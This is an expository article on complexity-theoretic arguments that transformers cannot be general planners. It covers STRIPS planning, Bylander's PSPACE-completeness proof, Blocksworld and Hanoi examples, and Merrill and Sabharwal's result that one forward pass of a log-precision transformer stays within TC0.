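# Computational complexity arguments against transformers as general planners

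## Planning problems, complexity classes and forward passes

Classical planning is the problem of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a fully known initial state to a goal, when every action has exactly one predictable result. Examples include sliding-tile puzzles and routing parcels between depots, assuming that trucks never break down. The transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all large language models. Some researchers think computational complexity theory already shows, without experiments, that such a model cannot be a general planner. This theory studies how the time, memory or circuitry needed to solve a problem grows with the size of its instances.

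Deciding whether a planning problem has any solution seems to take an enormous amount of computation in the worst case, but one run of a transformer goes through the same modest number of sequential steps no matter how long the problem is. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) therefore lists AI planning among the problems that transformers cannot solve perfectly. The usual replies are that a language model runs many times before it finishes an answer, and that no practical planner solves every problem perfectly anyway.

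### Planning in STRIPS

STRIPS is the standard notation for classical planning. A STRIPS instance has a finite set of facts, each true or false at any moment, and a set of actions. Its initial state specifies which facts are true at the start, and its goal lists the facts that must be true at the end. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can be used, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. All other facts stay the same. A valid plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is used and the goal holds after the last one.

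Blocksworld is the stock example. Blocks stand on a table or on each other, and the facts are of the form "x is on y", "x is on the table" and "x is clear" (nothing sits on it). The actions are:

- Move x from y to the table. Preconditions: x is on y, and x is clear. Effects: x is on the table and y is clear; x is no longer on y.
- Move x from the table onto y. Preconditions: x is on the table, and both blocks are clear. Effects: x is on y; x is no longer on the table and y is no longer clear.
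- Move x from y onto z. Preconditions: x is on y, and x and z are clear. Effects: x is on z and y is clear; x is no longer on y and z is no longer clear.

Suppose there are three blocks. C sits on A, B stands by itself, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B is a valid plan. A plan that starts by moving A onto B is invalid because C is on top of A. Moving C to the table and then A onto B is legal but unhelpful. It achieves half the goal, but B can't be moved onto C until A is taken off B again.

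Satisficing planning means finding any valid plan. A plan that puts C on top of B before moving it to the table takes four steps instead of three, but it still counts. Optimal planning means finding a shortest or cheapest plan, which here has three steps because every block has to move at least once. Complexity theorists prefer yes-or-no questions, so Helmert and Röger (2025) pair each task with one in *Computational Complexity of Planning*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Basel. For satisficing planning, the question is whether an instance has a plan, which is called plan existence. For optimal planning, it is whether the instance has a plan that costs at most K, which is called bounded-cost plan existence.

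Planning is difficult because a short description can represent a huge number of states. With n facts, there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. Many are physically impossible: three blocks give 12 facts and 4,096 combinations, but only 13 possible arrangements. Even so, the number of possible arrangements grows quickly. Ten blocks need only 110 facts but have nearly 59 million arrangements.

### Worst cases, reductions and completeness

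Complexity theory usually measures difficulty in the worst case. A procedure runs in polynomial time if some fixed power of n, such as n², bounds its running time on every instance of size n. A problem can therefore be hard in this sense even if most of its instances are easy. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow tells students that good tools now solve many practical instances of problems that textbooks once gave as reasons to give up.

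Theorists compare problems using reductions, which are quick translations of every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. Helmert and Röger give a reduction from plan existence to bounded-cost plan existence. An instance with n facts has at most 2ⁿ states, and a plan never needs to visit the same state twice, so any solvable instance has a plan with at most 2ⁿ − 1 actions. The reduction sets the cost bound to c × (2ⁿ − 1), where c is the highest cost of any action. A plan within this bound exists exactly when some plan exists. The bound can be huge, but writing it down takes only about n more binary digits than writing c, so the translation is quick. Anyone who can solve the bounded-cost problem can therefore solve plan existence with little extra work.

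A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Complete problems are the hardest in their class, and they all reduce to one another. Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. Because of these reductions, a fast method would also yield fast methods for three-colouring maps, the travelling salesman problem and tens of thousands of other problems.

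Those problems are complete for the class NP. Deciding whether a plan exists is complete for PSPACE, which appears to be a much larger class. It contains the problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size, however long the computation takes. Tom Bylander proved this in the 1990s by showing how to translate any computation with limited memory into a planning instance. Helmert and Röger give the same result for the bounded-cost version, so asking for a plan within a cost limit does not raise the worst-case complexity class. Extensions of classical planning can be harder. If actions can have several possible outcomes, the problem becomes complete for exponential time, even when the planner sees everything that happens. If numbers replace true-or-false facts, most versions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance.

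### From TC0 to PSPACE

PSPACE sits at the top of a chain of classes, each of which lies inside the next:

TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE

The first two are classes of circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of simple gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another even with unlimited parallel hardware.

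| Class | What defines it | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with gates that can count | Are more than half of these bits 1? |
| NC1 | Circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length | Does this long series of shuffles of five cards restore the original order? |
| L | Memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length, enough for a few pointers into the input | Does a route join two points in a network of two-way streets? |
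| NL | The same memory, plus the ability to guess and always guess well | The same question for one-way streets |
| P | Polynomial time | Can these if-then rules and prohibitions all hold at once? (Horn-clause satisfiability) |
| NP | Polynomial time to check a proposed solution | Can this logical formula be true? (satisfiability, or SAT) |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory and any amount of time | Does this planning instance have a plan? |

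Each circuit handles only one input length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each length. The family is uniform if a single simple program generates every circuit in it. Merrill and Sabharwal allow that program only logarithmic memory. Without a uniformity condition, a family can solve some undecidable problems, because each circuit can have the right answer for its input length built in, even if no algorithm can compute that answer. All circuit families discussed below are uniform.

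The sign ⊆ allows two classes to be equal. Complexity theorists mostly believe that every inclusion in the chain is strict, but they have not proved it for any pair of neighbours. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the first inclusion, between TC0 and NC1, as widely believed but not proved to be strict, and gives shuffles like those in the table as a candidate for separating the two classes. Kolaitis and Sengupta's August 2026 survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, lists even TC0 = P as an open question. At that point, no one had ruled out that shallow counting circuits can do everything that polynomial-time algorithms do.

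Some classes further apart are known to differ. By the space hierarchy theorem, which Richard Stearns, Juris Hartmanis and Philip Lewis proved in 1965, machines with substantially more memory can solve strictly more problems. The proof builds a machine that runs each smaller-memory machine on that machine's own description and gives the opposite answer, so it disagrees with each of them on at least one input. It follows that L and NL are both strictly smaller than PSPACE, and so is TC0, because it lies inside L. At least one of the three inclusions between NL and PSPACE must therefore be strict, but nobody knows which.

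AI systems settled many old questions in the autumn of 2026, so these claims need checking against recent results. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that they include a proof that coin flips add nothing to what a machine with logarithmic memory can do. OpenAI later added a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, according to the same blog's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). The result shows that L equals two randomized classes outside the chain, but it doesn't separate any classes within the chain. Fortnow also had the AI model Claude compile a catalogue of the theoretical computer science in the release, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), and none of the titles in it mentions a separation between classes in the chain.

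In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, in which circuits add and multiply numbers instead of handling bits. But algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, and Fortnow judges in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. The two companies also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability (SAT) takes time exponential in the number of variables. SAT therefore takes less time in the worst case than most people had assumed, but the refutation doesn't show that it is polynomial. After both results, Aaronson put the probability of P ≠ NP at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) and would not rule out a proof within days. Fortnow, writing on 3 December with the question still open, does not expect to live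 to see one.

The argument about planning does not depend on who is right, because it uses only the separation between TC0 and PSPACE, which has been established for decades. That separation would hold even if P equaled PSPACE and planning therefore had a polynomial-time algorithm.

### Forward passes and chain of thought

A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kolaitis and Sengupta set out the full computation. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In every layer, each position first gathers information from other positions by attention, which is a weighted average. Position i receives Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, where the vector vⱼ carries the information from position j and the weight αᵢⱼ depends on how well the two positions match. A small network then transforms the vector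 at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one new token, or into a yes or no. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all positions in parallel. A Blocksworld instance with ten thousand blocks therefore gets as many layers as one with three. The longer input requires more parallel work within each layer but no more sequential steps. This accounts for most of the resemblance to a constant-depth circuit. The rest comes from log precision, the assumption that numbers inside the network have a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. That is enough bits to identify any position in the input but too few to encode the whole input.

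Language models do not stop after one pass. They append the new token to the text and run again. If F(w) is the token that the model produces from text w, the text after one pass is w followed by F(w), the next pass applies F to that longer text, and so on. Chain of thought consists of tokens that a model writes this way and then reads back before it answers. After t of them the model has made t passes, each able to build on what the earlier ones wrote, so the number of sequential steps now grows with t. With enough intermediate tokens transformers get well beyond what TC0 circuits are known to do. (In these theorems the input can be arbitrarily long. Real models have a context window, a limit on the stretch of recent tokens they can read, and Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example.)

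### The argument in premises

The case against transformers as general planners then comes to this:

1. Plan existence is PSPACE-complete.
2. Any problem that a log-precision transformer decides in one forward pass is in TC0.
3. TC0 is strictly smaller than PSPACE.
4. **Therefore** no such transformer decides plan existence correctly on every instance in one forward pass.

The PSPACE-hardness of plan existence does imply that no transformer can decide it in one pass, but the proof depends on how much memory the reduction uses. If a transformer could decide plan existence in one pass, the problem would be in TC0 and therefore solvable in logarithmic memory. Any problem in PSPACE could then be solved by translating it into planning. If the translation also needed only logarithmic memory, PSPACE would equal L, which the space hierarchy theorem rules out. If we knew only that the translation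 takes polynomial time, we could conclude only that P = PSPACE, which nobody has disproved. Helmert and Röger claim only polynomial time for their translation, but logarithmic memory is enough because it writes out a near-identical action for each rule and each memory cell of the machine it encodes, which requires only a few counters.

This is why Merrill and Sabharwal list planning without a footnote. Their entries for satisfiability and Horn clauses have footnotes of the form "assuming TC0 ≠ NP" or "assuming TC0 ≠ P", but planning needs no such assumption. They caution that all the results on the list are asymptotic. Any given transformer gets some instances wrong, but those instances may be very large, and the theorem doesn't establish how large.

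People often shorten the conclusion to "language models cannot plan". That is a much bigger claim, and getting to it takes two more premises:

5. A language model gives its answer in one forward pass.
6. To be able to plan is to solve every instance.

Premise 5 is false of any model that writes out its reasoning first. Merrill and Sabharwal exclude such models from their formal setup because these models condition on their own earlier output. Even for a model that starts directly on the plan, the premise is not quite true, since each token of the plan takes another pass. Strictly, the conclusion at 4 covers only a yes-or-no answer. Someone who gives up premise 5 but still wants to say that language models cannot plan needs a separate argument about what many passes can do. That argument can't be about computability, because a transformer with unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing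 machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.

Without premise 6, a transformer could fail on infinitely many STRIPS instances and still solve every one it is given. For example, although STRIPS planning is hard in general, any Blocksworld problem with a possible goal arrangement can be solved in at most two moves per block by putting every block on the table and then building the goal stacks from the bottom up. Fortnow makes a similar point about NP in Computational Complexity: P ≠ NP could be true while neural nets work fine on the problems people care about. By the standard in premise 6, a conventional planning program that has to finish in polynomial time cannot plan either, because no polynomial-time algorithm solves every planning instance unless P = PSPACE.

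## The proof that classical planning is PSPACE-complete

The argument's first premise, that plan existence is PSPACE-complete, is a theorem. Bylander published a first version in 1991 and the full proof in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994). The proof shows how to decide plan existence with polynomial memory and how to translate every PSPACE problem into a planning problem.

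### Searching for a midpoint

An instance with 20 facts can have a shortest plan of up to 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 actions. A procedure that writes out the plan, or keeps a list of the states it has visited, may therefore need exponential memory. Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* that the working planners LAMA and BFWS store every state they generate. Bylander's procedure stores neither the plan nor the visited states. It answers the more general question of whether some plan of at most N actions leads from state S to state T.

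- If N is 1, check whether S and T are the same state or a single action turns S into T.
- If N is larger, try every possible state M as a midpoint. For each one, ask whether some plan of at most N/2 actions leads from S to M, and whether another leads from M to T. (If N is odd, round one half up and the other down.) Answer yes if both plans exist for some M.

To decide plan existence for n facts, run this from the initial state to each goal state in turn, with N = 2ⁿ.

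The procedure saves memory by reusing it. After checking the first half of the plan, it can erase its working and use the same space for the second half. At any moment it holds only one chain of unfinished questions, each covering half as many actions as the one before. Starting from 2²⁰ actions, the chain reaches single actions after 20 halvings, so the procedure needs to store only about 20 midpoints of 20 bits each, plus some bookkeeping. In general, the number of stored states is proportional to log N, and they take roughly n² bits.

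The algorithm is very slow. Each question can lead to two more for each of the 2ⁿ midpoints, so a problem with 20 facts can require up to 2⁴²⁰ checks of single actions. An ordinary search that records the states it has visited explores at most 2²⁰ states. The slowness doesn't matter for the theorem, because PSPACE puts no limit on time.

The midpoint trick goes back to Walter Savitch, who proved in 1970 that machines with polynomial memory can solve no more problems with guessing than without it. The lecture notes *Computational complexity of classical planning* (Helmert, 2009) use this theorem directly. A machine that can guess picks one action at a time, stores only the current state and the number of actions left, and accepts if it reaches the goal. By Savitch's theorem, a machine that never guesses can solve the same problem, still with polynomial memory.

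### Turning a computation into a plan

The other half of the proof uses Turing machines. A Turing machine has a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Its rules have the form "in internal state q, reading symbol a, write b, move the head one cell and switch to internal state r". For every problem in PSPACE, some Turing machine solves it using only polynomially many cells.

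The translation creates facts for the internal state, for the position of the head and for the symbol in each cell. Each rule then becomes one action per cell. (This is the version that Helmert and Röger teach. Bylander's splits each action into smaller ones.)

As a tiny case, take a machine that accepts a row of 1s if there is an even number of them. It starts in the internal state "even" at the first cell, and it has three rules:

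- Rule E: in "even", reading a 1, erase it, move right and switch to "odd".
- Rule O: in "odd", reading a 1, erase it, move right and switch to "even".
- Rule Y: in "even", reading a blank, switch to "accept".

With a tape of three cells, the planning instance has 12 facts: three for the internal state, three for the head, and six for the cells, since each cell holds either a 1 or a blank. Rule E at cell 1 becomes this action:

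- Preconditions: the internal state is "even", the head is at cell 1, and cell 1 holds a 1. Effects: the internal state is "odd", the head is at cell 2, and cell 1 is blank; the three preconditions are no longer true.

Three rules and three cells give nine actions, minus the two that would push the head off the end of the tape. The goal is that the internal state is "accept". If the tape starts with two 1s, the plan is E at cell 1, O at cell 2, Y at cell 3:

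| Action | Internal state afterwards | Head afterwards | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | even | cell 1 | 1, 1, blank |
| E at cell 1 | odd | cell 2 | blank, 1, blank |
| O at cell 2 | even | cell 3 | blank, blank, blank |
| Y at cell 3 | accept | cell 3 | blank, blank, blank |

If the tape starts with a single 1, the machine is in state "odd" when it reads the blank in cell 2. No action applies there, so the instance has no plan.

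The recipe works for any machine with limited memory. The limit is essential because every cell needs its own facts. A machine with k rules and m cells needs at most k × m actions, so the planning instance stays small even if the machine runs for exponentially many steps. The plan has one action for each step, so in that case it is exponentially long.

### Which restrictions make planning easier

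Bylander also wanted to know which features of the actions make planning this hard. In the 1994 encoding, each step of the machine takes three actions. For rule E at cell 1, the first action combines "the machine is in 'even' at cell 1" and "cell 1 holds a 1" into a single new fact, which records that the step is under way. The second erases the 1, and the third moves the head and switches to "odd". Each of these actions has at most two preconditions and two effects, so planning is still PSPACE-complete with that limit.

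The table gives Bylander's main results. A positive effect makes a fact true, and a negative one makes it false. A positive precondition requires a fact to be true, and a negative one requires it to be false.

| What the actions may have | Does a plan exist? | Does a plan of at most k actions exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Two positive preconditions, two effects | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
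| One precondition, any number of effects | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Any number of preconditions, one effect | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Only positive effects | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Only positive preconditions, one effect | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| One precondition, and a fixed limit on the number of goals | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| No preconditions | Polynomial | NP-complete |

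With only positive effects, a fact stays true once it becomes true. Every useful action makes at least one new fact true, so n facts never require more than n actions. A plan that short can be checked in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. It is also NP-hard, because negative preconditions can make one action permanently rule out another. In Bylander's encoding of satisfiability, one action sets a variable to true if nothing has set it to false, another does the reverse, and further actions mark the formula's clauses as satisfied. If the preconditions are all positive too, no action can block another, so a planner can apply every available action until no new facts become true, which takes polynomial time.

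Blocksworld fits the sixth row after a slight rewording. Bylander uses facts of the form "x is not on y", so moving a block to the table makes one fact true, and moving it from the table onto another block makes one false. Every solvable instance of this kind has a plan that first only makes facts true and then only makes facts false. In Blocksworld, such a plan puts every block on the table first. Finding a shortest Blocksworld plan, however, is NP-hard.

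Bylander speculated that planning with one effect and a fixed number of preconditions would fall into the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes between NP and PSPACE. A 2014 proof refuted this by showing that planning is PSPACE-complete even with two preconditions and one effect. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues reported in February 2026, in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, that the case with one precondition and one effect was NP-hard but that nobody knew whether it was in NP.

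The problem would be in NP if shortest plans never grew faster than some polynomial in the number of facts. Edelkamp and colleagues give an example with four facts whose shortest plan has 15 actions, the most that four facts allow. They used a SAT solver to prove that the maximum is 29 actions for five facts, out of a conceivable 31, and 39 for six, out of 63. The proof for six facts took about two weeks of computing. For seven facts they found a plan of 50 actions but didn't show that it was the longest. In the larger families of examples they examined, plan length grows only quadratically, reaching 176 actions for 16 facts. These results suggest that the problem is in NP, but small cases can't settle how plan length grows. They also asked the language model DeepSeek for a proof, but the one it produced fails on their four-fact example.

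### Long plans with easy choices

The argument against transformers often runs two things together: how long a plan is, and how hard it is to choose the next action. A binary counter separates them. It has n facts, x₁ to xₙ, one for each bit, with x₁ the lowest. All of them start false and the goal is to make all of them true. There is one action aᵢ for each bit:

- Preconditions: xᵢ is false and all lower bits are true. Effects: xᵢ becomes true and all lower bits become false.

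Each action adds 1 with a carry. For three bits, the plan goes through 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111, using the seven actions a₁, a₂, a₁, a₃, a₁, a₂, a₁. For n bits, it needs 2ⁿ − 1 actions, the maximum length of a shortest plan with n facts. A computer that printed a million actions a second would need nearly 36 years to print the plan for 50 bits.

Yet the planner never has to choose between actions, because only one applies in each state before the goal, the one for the lowest bit that is still 0. Deciding whether a plan exists is even easier, since the answer is yes for every n. Any action in the plan can also be computed without working out the earlier ones. Action number t is aᵢ, where 2ⁱ⁻¹ is the largest power of two that divides t, so the millionth action is a₇.

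The Towers of Hanoi puzzle is similar. The player must move a tower of d discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To get d discs from peg A to peg C, the player moves the top d − 1 to B, then the largest to C, then the d − 1 from B to C. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so d discs take 2ᵈ − 1 moves. With three discs, numbered from the smallest, the discs move in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, the same order as in the counter.

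In most Hanoi positions three moves are legal, two for the smallest disc and one for some other disc, but a simple rule picks the right one. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (2023) discusses a version for moving an odd number of discs from the first peg to the third. On every other move, the player shifts the smallest disc one peg to the left, wrapping around from the first peg to the third. In between, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. For an even number of discs, the smallest disc moves to the right instead. The player only has to remember whether the smallest disc moves next and whether the number of discs is odd.

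The whole plan also has a short description. It uses macros, which are named sequences of steps, with one macro for each number of discs and each ordered pair of pegs. Each macro is built from the macros for one disc fewer. With 64 discs this takes at most 384 macros of three steps each, although the plan has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ moves. *On-the-fly Macros* (2008) presents a polynomial-time algorithm that can find such descriptions, and defines a class of tractable problems that contains both Hanoi and a form of Blocksworld. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995) observe in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* that the length of the shortest Hanoi plan can be computed quickly, and that only writing the plan out takes exponential time.

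*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply to a study that tested language models on such puzzles, draws the same distinction between Hanoi, which takes exponentially many moves but constant work per move, and Blocksworld, whose plans are short but hard to optimise. (It also gives Hanoi a branching factor of 1, meaning one option per position, which is true only for a player who already follows the rule.) A language model that fails on a tall tower may therefore have no trouble choosing moves but be unable to write that many without a mistake.

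Planning can be hard even when the next action is easy to choose. In the Turing machine example, at most one action applied at any step. Bäckström and Jonsson (2014), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, note that the same holds for all the instances in Bylander's proof. Plan existence is therefore PSPACE-complete on a class of instances where finding the next action, if there is one, always takes polynomial time. The difficulty is in predicting whether a long forced sequence will end at the goal, which can be settled by following the sequence for up to 2ⁿ steps.

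Skipping ahead, which was easy with the counter, is also probably impossible in general. Bäckström and Jonsson construct instances with only one plan, which works through every satisfiability problem of a given size. At predictable positions, the plan contains one action if the current formula is satisfiable and a different one if it isn't. If every solvable instance had a plan with a compact description that let us quickly find the action at any given position, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to finitely many levels, which most theorists think doesn't happen.

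### Short plans with hard choices

Sometimes the hard part is choosing the first action. In another construction by Bäckström and Jonsson, the initial state encodes a logical formula and the plan has to open with one of two actions. The first commits the planner to proving that the formula is satisfiable, the second to proving that it isn't, and using either blocks the other. To prove that the formula is satisfiable, the planner sets the variables and checks the clauses one by one. To prove that it isn't, the planner has to step through all 2ⁿ assignments of the n variables with a binary counter and identify a false clause for each.

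Each of these instances has a plan, so deciding whether one exists is trivial. But only one first action can lead to the goal, and choosing it amounts to deciding whether the formula is satisfiable. If the formula is satisfiable, the plan is also short, with at most one action for each variable, one for each possible clause, and three more. So if an algorithm could output a valid plan for every solvable instance, taking only polynomial time before each action, then P = NP.

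One can also measure how much of the complexity comes from plan length. In *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal*, Bäckström and Jonsson (2011) ask whether an instance has a plan of at most ℓ actions, but write ℓ as ℓ strokes instead of in digits. An instance that allows a million actions is then at least a million symbols long, and checking a plan takes time polynomial in the length of the input. With this padding, STRIPS planning is only NP-complete. If NP and PSPACE differ, the extra complexity without padding comes from exponentially long plans, though choosing among actions is still NP-hard with it.

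Drexler and colleagues count choices directly. They give a planner a set of rules for one domain, most of which work whichever way the planner applies them. A special kind of rule marks the points where the planner may have to try several objects and backtrack. If a run passes at most k such points, with at most B candidates at each, there are at most Bᵏ sequences of choices to try. A plan with a thousand actions but only three choices among ten objects each needs at most a thousand attempts. These rule sets only produce plans of polynomial length, so they can't solve Hanoi, where the choices are easy but the plan is too long. Unless NP = PSPACE, they also can't solve Sokoban in general, a box-pushing puzzle in which a single legal push can leave a box permanently stuck.

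### Fixed domains and actions with variables

In Bylander's theorem, each planning instance includes its own set of actions. Different Turing machines give different sets, and a general planner has to handle all of them. In practice, people usually write a domain once, as a few action schemas with variables, such as "move x from y onto z", and then pose many problems that differ only in their objects, initial state and goal. Bylander counts b³ − b² actions for b blocks, so the three Blocksworld schemas stand for 18 actions with three blocks and 900 with ten.

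Erol and colleagues proved that planning is EXPSPACE-complete if the schemas are part of the input and can have any number of variables. It then needs memory exponential in the size of the input. For example, a relation with 20 places over two objects yields 2²⁰ facts, so writing down a single state takes over a million bits. EXPSPACE is strictly larger than PSPACE, again by the space hierarchy theorem, so this result strengthens the case against deciding plan existence in one forward pass. If the number of variables has a fixed limit, expanding the schemas into ordinary actions takes polynomial time, so the problem is in PSPACE again.

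Fixing the schemas in advance also keeps planning within PSPACE, and Erol and colleagues show that it is still PSPACE-complete for some domains. One can see why by moving the Turing machine's rules from the actions to the initial state, as facts of the form "in q, reading a, write b, move right and switch to r". Two schemas, one for moving right and one for moving left, can then run any machine. Sokoban is a more natural example of a PSPACE-complete domain. But Blocksworld is polynomial, and most benchmark domains are NP-complete or easier.

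The theorem doesn't show that planning within a single domain is PSPACE-complete. Applying the argument to a transformer that plans in only one domain requires showing that that domain is hard, which can be done for Sokoban but not for Blocksworld.

Knowing the actions beforehand does not always help, however. Suppose a planner could study a set of facts and actions for as long as it liked and keep notes of polynomial length, before seeing any initial state or goal. Bäckström and Jonsson prove that if such notes were always enough to decide plan existence in polynomial time, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Their proof uses only one set of actions for each number of variables, and the initial state selects the formula.

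## Proofs about what one forward pass can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal's main theorem is the argument's second premise, that a log-precision transformer can decide only TC0 problems in one forward pass. They prove it by converting the transformer, layer by layer, into a circuit of counting gates. The proof holds for any weights, so training cannot remove the limit.

### Turning layers into circuits

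The building block is a lookup table. After each layer, every position in a text of n tokens holds a vector of c × log₂ n bits, for some constant c. Those bits have only nᶜ possible settings, so a circuit can store any function of the vector as a table. The circuit has three levels: gates that negate input bits, one gate to detect each possible setting, and one gate for each output bit. If n is 1,000 and c is 2, the vector has about 20 bits and the table has about a million rows. Such a circuit would be impractical to build, but its size is polynomial in n.

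To reproduce one layer of the transformer, the circuit does the following:

1. Score each pair of positions. The score depends only on the two vectors, so a table can supply it, and the tables for all pairs work at the same time.
2. Add up the scores at each position. Dividing by this total turns them into attention weights.
3. Multiply each vector by its weight, using another table.
4. Add up the weighted vectors.
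5. Combine the result with the position's old vector, again using a table. This covers the small network that follows attention.

A table can't handle the additions, because the n vectors together have n × c × log n bits and the table would need exponentially many rows. But threshold gates, which can count, can add n numbers in some constant depth D. (Merrill and Sabharwal convert the floating-point numbers into long whole numbers, add those exactly and round the sum.) Each layer of the transformer uses three tables and two additions, which together take 9 + 2D levels of gates. Three more levels produce the initial vectors, so a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2D) × L. This depth doesn't depend on n, because the additional and bigger tables that a longer text needs are placed side by side.

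The construction so far gives a circuit for every input length, but the family is uniform only if one machine with logarithmic memory can print all the circuits. Merrill and Sabharwal's machine uses a few counters to step through the layers, the positions and the rows of each table. It computes each row as it prints it, so the functions inside the transformer must also need only logarithmic memory. Ordinary neural network operations on short numbers meet this requirement. The machine also pads tables of the same kind to equal size so that it can calculate where each wire goes instead of storing the layout.

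The theorem came after several results about simplified transformers. Under hard attention, a position reads only from the position with the highest score, or averages equally over those that tie. As Merrill and Sabharwal recount, papers from 2020 and 2022 placed transformers with hard attention in AC0, the class of constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates. Such circuits can't tell whether most of their input bits are 1. That bound holds only if each position reads from a single position. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) points out that transformers with averaging can do some things that AC0 circuits cannot. Another 2022 paper placed transformers with averaging in non-uniform TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem covers any attention function, including the soft weighted averages that real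 models use.

If the numbers inside the network have a constant number of bits, soft attention is again limited to AC0. London and Kanade model this with numbers that stick at a maximum value. With three bits before the point and three after, the maximum is 7.875. Adding 1s from eight positions or from 800 gives the same 7.875, so the sum can't be used to count past seven.

Log precision is a reasonable idealisation of real models, even though they use a fixed number of bits per number, typically 16 or 32, which might suggest that AC0 is the right class for them. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, enough to give a separate label to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ positions, far more than any text the model receives will have. London and Kanade cite a proof that transformers remain in TC0 even with polynomially many bits.

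Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallelism. TC0 problems are those that enough processors can solve in constant time, and the transformer was designed to work in parallel because that makes training on huge amounts of text practical. They conjecture a "parallelism tradeoff", in which any architecture as parallelizable as the transformer will have similar limits. The tradeoff concerns only computation within a pass, but if it holds, switching to another architecture that trains equally fast would not help. They present this as speculation. They also suggest, without evidence, that the limit could be an advantage, because being restricted to shallow computations could make useful patterns easier to learn.

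### Why excluding planning needs no conjecture

Suppose some log-precision transformer decided plan existence correctly on every instance in one pass. This leads to a contradiction in three steps.

1. A machine with logarithmic memory could then decide plan existence too. It evaluates the transformer's circuit starting from the output gate. To evaluate a gate, it goes through the gate's inputs one by one and counts the 1s. If an input comes from another gate, it pauses and evaluates that gate first. For each paused gate it stores the gate's number, its place in the list of inputs and the count so far, which takes a multiple of log n bits. The depth is constant, so only a constant number of gates are ever on hold. The whole circuit is too big to store, but because it is uniform, the machine can regenerate any part of it when needed.
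2. The same would be true of every problem in PSPACE, since each of them translates into planning using only logarithmic memory. The translated instance may also be too long to store, so the machine recomputes each symbol whenever it has to read it.
3. This contradicts the space hierarchy theorem, by which some problems in PSPACE need more than logarithmic memory.

None of the steps relies on an unproved conjecture. But showing that one forward pass can't solve satisfiability, or planning within a single NP-complete domain, would require proving that TC0 ≠ NP. Showing the same for connectivity in undirected graphs, which is complete for L, would require proving that TC0 ≠ L. Both questions are open. The permanent, a sum computed from the entries of a matrix that counts perfect matchings, is an intermediate case. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that TC0 circuits can't compute it if they meet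 a stricter uniformity condition than the one in the theorem about transformers.

The argument also extends from yes-or-no answers to a model that starts writing its plan immediately, because such a model gets many passes but only one before it commits to a first action. For any planning instance, whether it has no plan is also a PSPACE question, since a machine can decide whether a plan exists and reverse the answer. The instance can therefore be translated into a second one that has a plan exactly when the original has none. The two can then be merged using a choice of first action like the one in Bäckström and Jonsson's construction. The plan must begin with either "left", which permits only the original's actions, or "right", which permits only the second instance's actions, and solving either instance achieves the goal.

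Choosing the right opening amounts to deciding whether the original instance has a plan, so no log-precision transformer can choose correctly in one pass for every solvable instance. Later passes can't correct a wrong choice, because each opening rules out the other.

### If the weights may change with the input size

A single trained model is uniform in the required sense because its weights are a fixed list that doesn't depend on the input. If each input size instead has its own model with arbitrary weights, the circuits form a non-uniform family, and step 1 fails because the machine can't regenerate them.

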